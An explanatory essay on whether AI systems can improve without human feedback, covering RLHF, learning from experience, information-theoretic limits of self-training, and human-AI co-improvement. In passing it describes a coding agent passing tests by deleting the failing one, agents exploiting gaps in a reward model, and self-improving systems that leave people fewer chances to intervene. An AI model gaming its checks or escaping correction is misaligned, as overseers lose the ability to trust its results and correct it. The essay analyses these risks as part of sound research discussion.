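# Whether AI systems still need human feedback and steering to improve, and what is lost when people cannot correct them

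## How people's feedback enters the making of an AI system

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by predicting the next piece of text. Developers build them in stages, and people contribute at nearly every stage. People wrote the text a model first learns from. They also write example answers, choose the better of two answers, decide what the model should aim at, and complain when it goes wrong. Some researchers think this human part now slows progress and should shrink, while others think a system cut off from people cannot keep improving, or cannot improve in ways that people want.

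The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing which kind of human contribution each side means. A rater who votes on answers, for example, does a different job from an engineer who halts a training run.

### The stages of making a model

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, mostly web pages. The pretrained model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer a question. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and some facts about the calendar year 2009. Given the same words, Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by training Llama 3.1 further, gave only Bush's name and the dates of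 his two terms.

This further work, called post-training, turns a model that continues text into a usable assistant or agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps). Lambert divides it into three methods. In instruction tuning, the model imitates example answers, called demonstrations. Preference tuning uses judgements about which answer is better. The newest method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a known answer to a maths problem or a unit test, which is a short program that checks whether a piece of code works.

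| Stage | What the model does | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Learns to predict text | The text, and rules for which text to keep |
| Demonstrations | Imitates example answers | Prompts and model answers |
| Comparisons | Learns which answers raters prefer | Votes, and the guidelines for voting |
| Automatic checks | Attempts problems that a program can mark | Problems, known answers, tests |
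| Evaluation | Sits tests before release | The choice of tests, and judgement where no test exists |
| Release | Begins to serve users | The decision to release, and the limits on use |
| User reports | Answers in daily use | Thumbs up or down, choices between two answers, complaints |

Models have taken over some of people's role in making AI systems, even in pretraining. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which a Llama model graded human-written web pages for educational value. A filter trained on those grades kept only the pages it scored highly, and models trained on those pages did better on standard tests.

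### Feedback, steering and correction

Feedback is information about how good an output was, such as a rating, a vote, an edit or a test result. Steering means choosing a system's aims, in its training or its instructions. Correction means detecting that a system is doing something wrong and then changing, retraining or stopping it.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that has to resolve a written fault report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The report steers the agent by setting its goal. The agent writes a repair, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, so it gets plenty of feedback with no person present. But if it makes the tests pass by deleting the one that fails, the feedback will look excellent, and somebody has to notice and intervene. Tayal and colleagues point out that a remark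 in the middle of a task redirects that one attempt without changing the model, whereas training on the remark changes the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, and so affects all later work.

A system can therefore do without one of these and still need the others. A model that practises on maths problems with known answers doesn't need people to judge its answers, but someone still has to decide what to reward and how much. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that a check against a known solution does not settle this, because developers may also care about the style, consistency or length of an answer.

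A human is in the loop when a process cannot continue without a person's input or approval. Human feedback does not always require this. Developers can train a model in June on votes cast in March by raters who are no longer involved. A manager who must approve every release is in the loop even if they have never rated an answer.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback, step by step

The best-known way of using votes is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It addresses the problem that nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People can usually tell a better answer from a worse one, however, and Lambert says this is far easier than writing a good answer.

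Developers start with a model that has already learned from demonstrations. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and a rater picks one. The chosen answer may still be wrong, because the rater only has to decide which of the two is better.

Next, developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score, r. They connect scores to votes through the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons:

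P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Only the gap between the two answers' scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the votes people cast as probable as possible. In practice, they minimise a loss, which for each vote is −log P(winner beats loser).

Suppose a reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%. If the rater votes for A, the loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37, and training widens the gap slightly. If the rater votes for B, the loss is −log 0.31, about 1.17, and training narrows the gap with an adjustment more than twice as large, because the model considered that vote less likely. After many thousands of votes, the scores predict how raters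 would judge answers they have never seen.

Reinforcement learning then begins. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the average of

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and π₀ the probability under the starting model. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the start. (Its average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) The number β sets how strong the penalty is. With β at 0.2, an answer that scores 1.2 and has become ten times as likely as it was pays a penalty of 0.46 and counts for 0.74. A stranger answer that scores 1.5 but has become a thousand times as likely pays 1.38, which leaves 0.12. Developers add the penalty because the reward model is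 only a stand-in for the raters, and pushing a stand-in too hard eventually makes the real thing worse, a failure known as overoptimisation.

No person takes part in this last stage. The raters' influence arrives entirely through the fitted scores.

### Two results that made the method standard

Learning from human judgements is older than language models, but using a person directly as the source of reward takes too much of people's time when training requires thousands of hours of practice. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that a reward model fitted to people's judgements could cut the number needed by roughly a factor of a thousand. They trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari video games without giving them the true score. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task before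 comparing pairs of one- to two-second video clips, taking three to five seconds per comparison.

On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true score. The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. The agents matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but on Qbert the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which it is unclear how to write a reward, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time. The evidence is limited because each curve for real human feedback comes from a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the comparisons on two of the robotics tasks.

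Another experiment in the same work shows what can happen when feedback stops early. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the agents exploited what it missed. In Pong, a table-tennis game, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. Human error cannot explain the result, because the comparisons in this test came from a program that knew the true score. As an agent changes during training, it gets into situations that the early comparisons never covered.

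Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 and named the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. The demonstration set had some 13,000 prompts and the comparison set 33,000. For each comparison prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which yielded up to 36 pairs. The reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts without human labels.

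Raters preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, which had 1.3 billion parameters (another word for weights), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In the raters' view, a modest amount of human judgement had improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in size. When the models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

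Ouyang and colleagues also tested InstructGPT on contractors who had produced no training data, and they preferred it at about the same rate as those who had. This addresses the worry that the model had learned to please particular individuals, but it does not make the 40 contractors representative. Ouyang and colleagues describe the model as following the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, working on prompts that were over 96% English. Even within that group, two raters agreed only about 73% of the time, which limits how well any reward model can predict one rater's choice.

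### Three meanings of "improve"

InstructGPT also shows why it matters what someone means by saying a system has improved. They may mean that it scores higher on tasks with a known answer, that people find it more useful, or that it more reliably does what people want.

During training, raters increasingly preferred the model, but its scores fell on several public tests, including two of reading comprehension and one of translation from French. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced it by mixing some of the original pretraining into the reinforcement learning, without lowering raters' preference for the model. The tests also covered rather little of what customers did with the model. Contractors found that classification and question answering made up about 18% of use, and open-ended writing and brainstorming about 57%. These figures are from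 2022, before coding agents added a lot of work that a program can check.

Usefulness and reliably doing what people want can also conflict. A clear answer to a dangerous request is useful to the person who asked. The contractors had to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because the researchers cared most about those. On tasks where the answer should contain only what is in the supplied text, invented material fell from 41% of answers with GPT-3 to 21% after this training. Social bias did not change significantly in tests. An argument that AI can improve without people may therefore be right about test scores but leave open whether systems would become more useful or more reliably do what people want.

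### What post-training has added since

The three-stage recipe of demonstrations, comparisons and RLHF is now one part of a longer process, and less of the training material comes directly from people. Lambert, who revised his book in September 2026, traces the change through published recipes. Tülu 3, from late 2024, used about a million demonstrations, most of them written by other models, then about a million preference pairs, and finally verifiable rewards on some 10,000 prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek made verifiable rewards central to training its R1 model. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until the scores stopped rising, then brought back preference reward models at the end to refine the result. In 2026 several developers train separate specialist models, in mathematics or coding for example, and then train a single student model on feedback from all of them.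 Kimi K3 had nine such teachers and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. The student writes and receives feedback from the teachers' probabilities on every token (the word or word fragment that a model writes at each step).

Where no automatic check exists, developers increasingly use AI feedback, meaning ratings or critiques that a model produces in place of a person. An early and influential form is Constitutional AI, from the company Anthropic. People write a list of principles, which a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. A model then picks the better of two answers for the preference data. People no longer compare the answers themselves, but they still steer the system through the principles. Rubrics apply the same idea to a single prompt. For a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, one rubric's criteria are that there are exactly five, that each comes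 from a different culture and period, and that the whole conveys some mystery. A model scores each criterion, and the scores are added up to give a reward. The drawback, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, is a strong dependence on the quality of the checker, meaning the program, model or person that decides whether to accept an output.

AI feedback is attractive largely because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that a single human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he says, human judgements are noisy but not strongly biased, while models' judgements are consistent but biased. Several studies have found that models favour their own answers. Collecting more AI judgements does little to correct a bias they all share. Lambert concludes that AI feedback has not replaced human data, and reports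 that companies regard good human data as a competitive advantage. For the same reason, outsiders do not know what mixture of human and AI feedback the leading models use.

Pretraining also limits what the later stages can do. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified setting and concluded that reinforcement learning succeeds only if the base model already gives the wanted behaviour enough probability, because a model cannot earn a reward for something it never tries. It is less clear how far this holds for the largest training runs. Lambert thinks the view that post-training draws out abilities the base model already has fits light recipes better than the heavy ones now used at the frontier.

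A system self-improves when it raises its own performance without continuing human input. Yang and colleagues require that the process run without ongoing human annotation or manual correction, and that each round build on the last. They allow other models, checkers and reward models to take part, and envision people only starting the process. A model that trains on its own checked answers is improving itself, even if people designed the method. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems also take over the research, building more capable successors that in turn build their own.

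## The case that human feedback slows AI progress

Researchers who want AI systems to improve themselves often begin with the shortcomings of human teachers, who write slowly, charge for their time, disagree with one another and overlook some good answers. These complaints can support two different claims. The weaker claim is that having a person label each output is an inefficient way to train a system. The stronger claim is that a system should keep improving without anyone supplying data, judging results or approving the next step. Someone can accept the weaker claim and still want people to choose what the system does and be able to shut it down.

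### A limited supply of human data

David Silver, who helped build the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, set out much of this case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They write that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the high-quality data that could improve a strong system. They also say that progress from imitating human data alone is demonstrably slowing, but they give no figures.

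Expert labels are scarce too. Yang and colleagues argue that the cost of building large labelled datasets rises quickly while the number of available experts stays limited. Once a model can solve undergraduate problems, finding its mistakes takes a better mathematician, and there are fewer of those.

Developers can get more from existing text by selecting it more carefully. Craw4LLM, a method from Yang and colleagues, estimates how useful each web page would be for training before downloading it. It achieved over 95% of the performance of an ideal selection while downloading only 21% of the pages. But selection is limited to text that already exists, and Silver and Sutton want knowledge that nobody has written down yet, such as new theorems.

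Their main example is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by working with software that checks each step of a proof.

AlphaProof is good evidence for the weak claim, at least in a field where software can check the work. It is poor evidence for the strong claim, because people wrote the first hundred thousand proofs and decided that the program should prove theorems. A shortage of labels is a reason to use them where they matter most, but it has little bearing on who should choose a system's aim, since choosing an aim takes hardly any data.

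Critics of human data also disagree about what should replace it. Yang and colleagues consider synthetic data, which a model writes for its own training, the most autonomous source because it requires no outside input. Silver and Sutton think an improving system would quickly outgrow any fixed procedure for producing such data. Sutton has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he and his co-founder Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so a system has to keep updating its approximations of it.

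### Speed and cost

Suppose developers want 50,000 comparisons and each takes a rater two minutes. That comes to about 1,670 hours, or nearly ten months of full-time work for one person. At Lambert's estimate of one to ten dollars or more per human judgement, the comparisons would cost from $50,000 to over $500,000. AI judgements at less than a cent each would cost under $500. If a unit test takes one second, a single processor could mark 50,000 programs in about 14 hours, and a thousand processors could do it in under a minute.

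The contrast is real but exaggerates the delay in ordinary RLHF. Forty contractors, about as many as Ouyang and colleagues used, could finish the comparisons in roughly a week, after which the reward model does the scoring.

Human feedback becomes too slow when a person has to judge every attempt. At two minutes each, AlphaProof's hundred million proofs would take about 3.3 million hours to check, or some 1,700 years of full-time work for one person. Longer work also takes more time to judge. Two minutes may be enough to compare two short answers, but if comparing two large programs takes an hour, the original 50,000 comparisons would take 50,000 hours.

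This is a very strong argument against labelling each output. It is weaker against having a person set the reward before training begins, because that work doesn't grow with the number of attempts. Approvals are harder to defend, because when a process has to wait for a person at every stage, speeding up everything else makes the waiting a larger share of the total time and limits the overall gain (Amdahl's law). The argument therefore gives some support to the strong claim, but a delay can be worthwhile. Someone who wants to remove an approval has to show that the delay does more harm than the mistakes the approval prevents would.

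### Noise

Raters also disagree. Two of Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed about 73% of the time, when tossing coins would have produced 50% agreement. A simple calculation gives a sense of how noisy that makes a single vote. Assume that one answer in each pair really is better and that raters make mistakes independently, each with probability e. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

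(1 − e)² + e² = 0.73

which gives e ≈ 0.16. About one vote in six would be wrong. A majority of three raters would be wrong about 7% of the time and a majority of five about 3%, but developers would pay three or five times as much for each comparison. A program that compares a maths answer with a known solution returns the same verdict every time.

But many requests have no single best answer. If one person wants a short reply and another wants a thorough one, neither is wrong, and a majority vote overrules one of them. An automatic check would also have to build in somebody's preference.

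So noise in human feedback is a reason to use automatic checks where a right answer exists, and to collect more votes or write clearer guidelines where people make mistakes. It is a weak reason to remove people who disagree because they want different things, since that disagreement is part of what developers need to know.

### The ceiling

More raters would not help if all of them failed to recognise the better answer, because their votes would only make the reward model more confident in the wrong ranking. Suppose an ordinary answer deserves 6 out of 10 and an unusual one 9, but raters think the unusual one deserves 4. They vote for the ordinary answer, the reward model learns to score it higher, and reinforcement learning makes the unusual answer less likely.

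Silver and Sutton call this kind of rating "human prejudgement" because the expert decides whether an action is good before seeing its consequences. They say relying on it usually leads to an "impenetrable ceiling", meaning that an agent can't discover a better strategy that its raters undervalue.

AlphaGo is the standard example. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move was so unconventional that expert commentators were sure it was a mistake, but it later proved to be a key to winning. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, points out that human raters might have marked such a move down. AlphaGo did not need their approval because a game of Go ends with a winner. A business plan, however, may not produce a clear result for years, and even then people may dispute what caused it.

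Yang and colleagues write that as models approach or pass human level, human feedback "may" stop being informative enough for further improvement "in certain domains". They offer this as a motive for research on self-improvement. The Bradley–Terry model shows how it could happen. If raters cannot tell two answers apart, their votes split evenly, the fitted scores come out equal, and training does not favour the better answer. The hedges matter because the limit would arrive at different times in different fields. It also depends on what people can recognise, which often goes well beyond what they can produce, as with the backflips in Christiano and colleagues' study.

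Silver and Sutton extend the argument from how answers are judged to how agents reason. They suggest that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making predictions and running experiments. Silver and Sutton warn that an agent that doesn't test its ideas against the world in a similar way becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

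That history also weakens the step to the strong claim, because humans overturned those ideas themselves once they had a way to find out that they were wrong, and nobody had to remove them from the process. The ceiling argument is a serious objection to making a rater's first impression the final test of quality, but it does not show that people should stop choosing goals or looking at results.

### Learning from experience

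Silver and Sutton propose instead that agents learn mainly from experience, meaning data an agent generates by interacting with its environment. As the agent's behaviour changes, it meets new situations, so its training data changes too, unlike a fixed collection of human examples.

They expect these agents, unlike chatbots, to learn over months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation. An agent would operate computers and scientific instruments as well as exchange text with a user. It might also build a world model, which predicts the consequences of its actions, and use it to plan. A health assistant, for example, could predict how recommending a local gym would affect someone's sleep, then update the model from real measurements.

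The most important change is to use grounded rewards, which are signals that come from the environment after the agent has acted. An educational assistant could use a student's exam results, and an agent looking for a stronger material could use its measured tensile strength. A person can also supply the signal, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was tasty. An expert who only reads the recipe and predicts that the cake will be good is prejudging it. Silver and Sutton therefore object mainly to judging actions without seeing their consequences, and their proposal still includes human feedback.

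They also see that a system pursuing one fixed signal would be hard for users to steer. Their proposed remedy is a reward function that combines signals according to the user's goal. If someone asks to get fitter, a very simple version might be

reward = a × (hours of sleep) + b × (daily steps) − c × (resting heart rate)

where a, b and c set the importance of each measurement. (Silver and Sutton imagine a neural network doing this more flexibly.) The agent learns to raise the reward, while the user's reports of satisfaction adjust the reward function itself. If the assistant keeps urging an injured user to walk, the user can complain, and the system can reduce b. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal and the environment's signals below it. A small amount of human data could then guide a large amount of autonomous learning.

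This is a sketch of a possible design that no experiment has tested. It also brings back part of the ceiling problem, because the user's satisfaction is still a human judgement. People can say whether they feel rested, but most cannot tell whether a programme has reduced their risk of a stroke ten years from now. Grounded measurements help only if someone chooses measurements that track what the user cares about.

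### Who wants people out of the loop

Silver and Sutton make an ambitious version of the weak claim. They want AI to learn far more from experience than from human data, but they would still have users set goals, report satisfaction and correct a reward that has gone wrong. Silver's reasons for wanting to reduce human data are partly scientific. Physics World reported that he told an audience in Heidelberg in 2025 that supplying existing human knowledge does not answer the deepest question for AI, which is how it can learn for itself. Silver (2025) called the move away from human data "inevitable" in the abstract of *The Era of Experience*, a talk that November. One of his examples was DiscoRL, which he credits with discovering better reinforcement learning algorithms than any designed by people.

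Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue the idea. The company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, partners at Sequoia, one of the company's investors, describe the plan more starkly than Silver and Sutton did: "No pre-training. No imitation." The plan excludes copying human data, but that does not mean giving up control of the system. In reinforcement learning, Kahn explains, the person training the model still sets the reward.

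Yang and colleagues come closer to the strong claim, since they want people only to start the process. They would automate even evaluation, because human evaluation does not scale, and they expect the automated results to help steer the model's development. The system would then take over some steering as well as feedback. But they define self-improvement by how the learning loop runs, and people could still have a way to shut down a fully automated loop.

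Opponents sometimes describe the goal in stronger terms. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, say that self-improving AI "seeks to eliminate humans from the loop as quickly as possible". The two Meta researchers want people and AI systems to improve AI together. They quote one enthusiast who expects AI to colonise the galaxy without humans playing a big role, a prediction that goes much further than Silver and Sutton's position.

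Someone can also build self-improving AI without holding that position. Jeff Clune, who co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company devoted to such systems, argues in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that the technology is inevitable, that its benefits probably outweigh its dangers, and that automated methods can help find and repair models' failures. These are reasons to develop the technology carefully, and none requires people to give up the ability to intervene.

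### The price in trust

Silver and Sutton concede that their approach will increase some safety risks. Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and so require "a high bar of trust and responsibility". Moving away from human data and ways of thinking may also make systems harder to interpret. Weston and Foerster cite the reduced opportunity to intervene in their argument for keeping people involved.

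In reply, Silver and Sutton suggest several ways in which learning from experience could make systems safer. One is that physical experiments, such as drug trials, take time, which may slow self-improvement. The delay would be much shorter in programming or mathematics, where a test may take seconds.

They also argue that an agent could notice when its behaviour concerns people and change course, and that trial and error could correct a bad reward. In the old thought experiment of a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible, they say, signs of human concern could lead to a change in the machine's reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". The safeguard works only if people notice the problem early enough and the system still responds when they object.

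## The case that systems cannot keep improving without people

People who doubt that AI can keep improving by itself may be making any of three claims. The first is that improvement without people is impossible. The second, more modest claim is that it is possible but slower than with people's help. The third is that a system could keep changing itself indefinitely, but only people can judge whether the changes are improvements. A theorem might settle the first claim, the second needs experiments, and the third depends partly on what "improve" means.

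### What a model can learn from its own outputs

The case for impossibility rests on a result from information theory, the data-processing inequality. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a quantity X takes the value x with probability p(x), the uncertainty about it, called its entropy, is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

which comes to one bit for a fair coin toss. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average amount by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X. Now suppose someone works out Z from Y alone, perhaps adding some randomness that has nothing to do with X. The inequality is

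I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

A clerk's summary of a witness statement, for example, can't contain more information about the crime than the statement does, unless the clerk knows something else about the case.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply this to a model that writes its own training data. Call the model after t rounds P(t), and suppose that neither the writing nor the training draws on any other source of information about X. Then

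I(P(t+1); X) ≤ I(P(t); X)

in every round and for every training method. What the model holds about X can stay the same or shrink, but it cannot grow.

The information a model lacks can be about what people want. Suppose an assistant's users either all want short answers or all want long ones, with equal probability, and the model's data contains no evidence about which. The model is missing one bit of information. It can write a million answers, grade them and train on the ones it grades highest, and its guess about the users will still have only a 50% chance of being right. Repeated training on its own outputs can make them less varied (researchers call extreme cases model collapse), so the model may end up always writing short answers, but that length is as likely to be wrong as right.

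Now let one user vote, and assume that such votes are right 80% of the time. The vote carries

1 − [−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2] ≈ 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits

and a model that follows it guesses correctly 80% of the time. More training on its own outputs leaves that figure at 80%, while more votes would raise it.

The training objective leads to a similar conclusion. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim consider a successor model R that learns to imitate text sampled from its predecessor Q. Its expected loss is

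H(Q) + KL(Q‖R)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of distance that RLHF uses to limit drift. The successor can't change the first term, and the second reaches its minimum of zero when R equals Q. Perfect training therefore produces an exact copy. Imperfect training produces something different, but nothing in the objective makes the difference an improvement. Developers who want a better model have to add some way of selecting what is better.

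### Computation and evidence from the world

The inequality limits how much information a model holds, which is different from how well the model can use it. In this sense, a student who knows the axioms of geometry already has all the information in the theorems that follow from them, but may be unable to prove any of them.

Zenil and colleagues quantify the difference with the example of a key in one of 1,024 drawers. The contents of the cabinet determine where the key is, which is 10 bits of information, but a person who has time to open only half the drawers gains 5.5 bits on average. With more time, they would learn more from the same cabinet.

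Go works like this on a vast scale. With unlimited time, a player could work out the best move in any position from the rules alone. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, used no human games and became stronger than any person by playing against itself. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that standard information theory makes AlphaZero appear to have learned almost nothing, because the theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. They propose another measure, epiplexity, for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. They say computation can create this kind of information, while Zenil and colleagues prefer to say it gives access to information that was already there. Either way, a system can become far more capable without new data.

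Language models can benefit in the same way, because they are often better at recognising a good answer than at writing one. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) had models write 50 answers to a question and keep the one they gave the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat the usual shortcut of choosing the most likely token at each step. They also trained models on the selected answers, so that the improvement carried over to later use. Huang and colleagues accept that the process can't create information that the model lacks. It works when the model is more confident in better answers. It would fail in the example of short and long answers, because the model's confidence is unrelated to what users want.

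Wang and colleagues' inequality also applies only while the loop stays closed. They note that outside data or a check against the truth can add information about X. Neither has to come from a person, since a unit test can supply such evidence, as can Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards, such as the measured strength of a material. Zenil and colleagues therefore distinguish between a system that is independent of human labour and one that is cut off from evidence. A system that runs its own experiments may need very little human work and still discover that it was wrong.

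They also show that outside data can keep correcting a model even as its share of the training data shrinks. In their simplified model, each generation trains on a mix of outside data and the previous generation's outputs. If the outside share is 1/2 in the first generation, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, only a hundredth of the original error remains after 99 generations, and the rest gradually disappears. If the share falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original error never goes away. A shrinking proportion of human data is therefore poor evidence that the data no longer corrects the model. It also matters how quickly the proportion shrinks and whether the data contain information the model lacks.

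It is therefore not true in general that AI systems cannot improve without people. It would be true of a system that had already computed everything it could from its data and had no contact with the world, but few people propose to build one.

### Wishes and criteria

A narrower claim still holds. No amount of computation will recover a fact that neither a system's data nor its environment supplies. One example might be the terms two business partners agreed to in an unrecorded conversation. Human preferences are the more important example, because unit tests and measurements of materials do not reveal them.

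A real model starts with more information about what people want than the example of short and long answers suggests. People wrote most of its pretraining text, including a great deal about what they like, fear and find fair. The model can use computation to work out many of their wishes from that text, just as it can work out good moves from the rules of Go. The text is less helpful for working out what a particular user wants now, or what people will want from a technology that doesn't exist yet.

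The missing information doesn't have to come from ratings. An assistant might notice that users stop reading its long answers halfway through. This evidence still comes from people, and under the data-processing inequality, the assistant could not make the improvement without observing them. So the argument shows that a system needs information from people about what they want, but not that a person must approve each step.

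The claim about judgement needs a similar restriction. Zenil and colleagues argue that a change counts as an improvement only relative to some criterion, and that if one family of models proposes the changes, sets the targets and judges the results, a rising score may only mean that the models' outputs have become more consistent with one another. They propose an independent check, such as a proof checker or an experiment. Such a check can apply a criterion without human help, but someone still has to choose the criterion, as with the rewards for maths answers.

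In Go, people decided long ago what counts as winning, and that decision does not need revisiting. Open-ended research is harder because the measures of success may have to change as the system enters unfamiliar areas. If the system revises them itself, people's original choice may have less and less influence on what it does. People could still steer the system by stepping in only rarely, but only if they can see when the old measures no longer serve them and change them. This is part of the value of being able to correct a system.

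### The proposal for co-improvement

None of this establishes that people make research faster. Weston and Foerster make that claim in their December 2025 paper. They use "co-improvement" to mean building AI systems specifically to do AI research with people, at every stage from choosing a problem to publishing the result.

They expect it to be faster because people and current AI systems are good at different things, and because AI cannot yet do all the research alone. They also argue that skills improve when developers target them. Models became much better at coding after companies put great effort into it, so a similar effort should make them better at research collaboration. Existing models already help with research, but mostly as a by-product of their general abilities.

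Their plan covers most of what an AI laboratory does. In condensed form, it assigns people and AI these joint tasks:

| Activity | What people and AI would do together |
|---|---|
| Finding problems | Set goals, identify current failures, suggest unexplored directions |
| Building benchmarks | Decide what a standard test should measure, then build and refine it |
| Inventing methods | Devise architectures, algorithms and training data |
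| Experimenting | Plan the experiment, write the code and run it |
| Analysing errors | Study successes and failures and use them in the next round |
| Safety | Develop methods, values and written principles for models |
| Infrastructure and use | Design computing systems and turn results into products |
| Communication | Draft papers and check that they are correct |
| Group research | Combine many people's views, structure debate and look for consensus |

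Weston and Foerster expect the same arrangement to improve safety, because people who take part at each stage can redirect the research and understand more of what the system is doing. They also hope that more capable AI will help repair its own faults. For example, they suggest that a system with superhuman ability in machine-learning theory might help people design provably safe AI.

Weston and Foerster support their claim of greater speed with earlier advances that combined new data with new methods, such as the labelled image collection ImageNet with the neural network AlexNet, or collections of instructions with RLHF. Human researchers took years and many wrong turns to find these combinations, so better research tools could plausibly shorten the search. But this argument compares people using better tools with people using worse ones. It can't show that people with AI will outperform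 AI alone, because no AI system at the time could have done the research by itself. Weston and Foerster ran no experiment on the question.

A later Meta study, *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), tested Weston's proposal by asking an AI agent to build benchmarks for research agents and varying how much direction it received. Weston co-wrote the study, so the test is not independent. The agent had ten rounds to make a set of ten tasks harder while keeping them valid. The researchers then gave the best version to Claude Opus 5, which had not helped build it. A lower score means a harder benchmark.

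Working alone, the agent produced a benchmark on which Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. The researchers then asked it for a benchmark about whether scientists' replies to peer reviewers resolve the reviewers' criticisms. Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the version the agent built from one sentence of direction, and 65.9 on the version it built from a detailed specification and selected source material. On another benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that have already failed, the corresponding scores were 90.7 and 84.4.

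Human help during the work also mattered. A third subject was faults in training code that lower performance without causing an error message, and the agent had stopped making progress on it after five rounds. The researchers split the run in two and gave one branch three instructions about how to build the tasks. That branch's best benchmark was harder for the agent's own model, which scored 64.2 on it and 88.1 on the other branch's best.

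Li and colleagues call all this human feedback, although most of it was steering, since people were telling the agent what to build and how. The results support the idea that detailed steering helps current agents, but the comparison has several weaknesses. The unaided result comes from a single run, in which the agent also chose its own subject. The detailed specifications came with selected sources, which may explain some of the benefit. The agent's own model also judged whether the benchmarks were valid. The scores leave out the hours people spent writing instructions, which would matter for a claim about speed. Li and colleagues expect the pattern to change as models improve, though they think nobody yet knows how to delegate the choice of which problems are worth making hard.

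### Whether people would keep their place

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the proposal sensible but hard to achieve. In *Import AI 437*, an issue of his newsletter, he wondered whether Weston and Foerster were "grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist", because he thought automated AI research would probably arrive soon. His doubt about whether co-improvement will happen leaves open whether it would be better.

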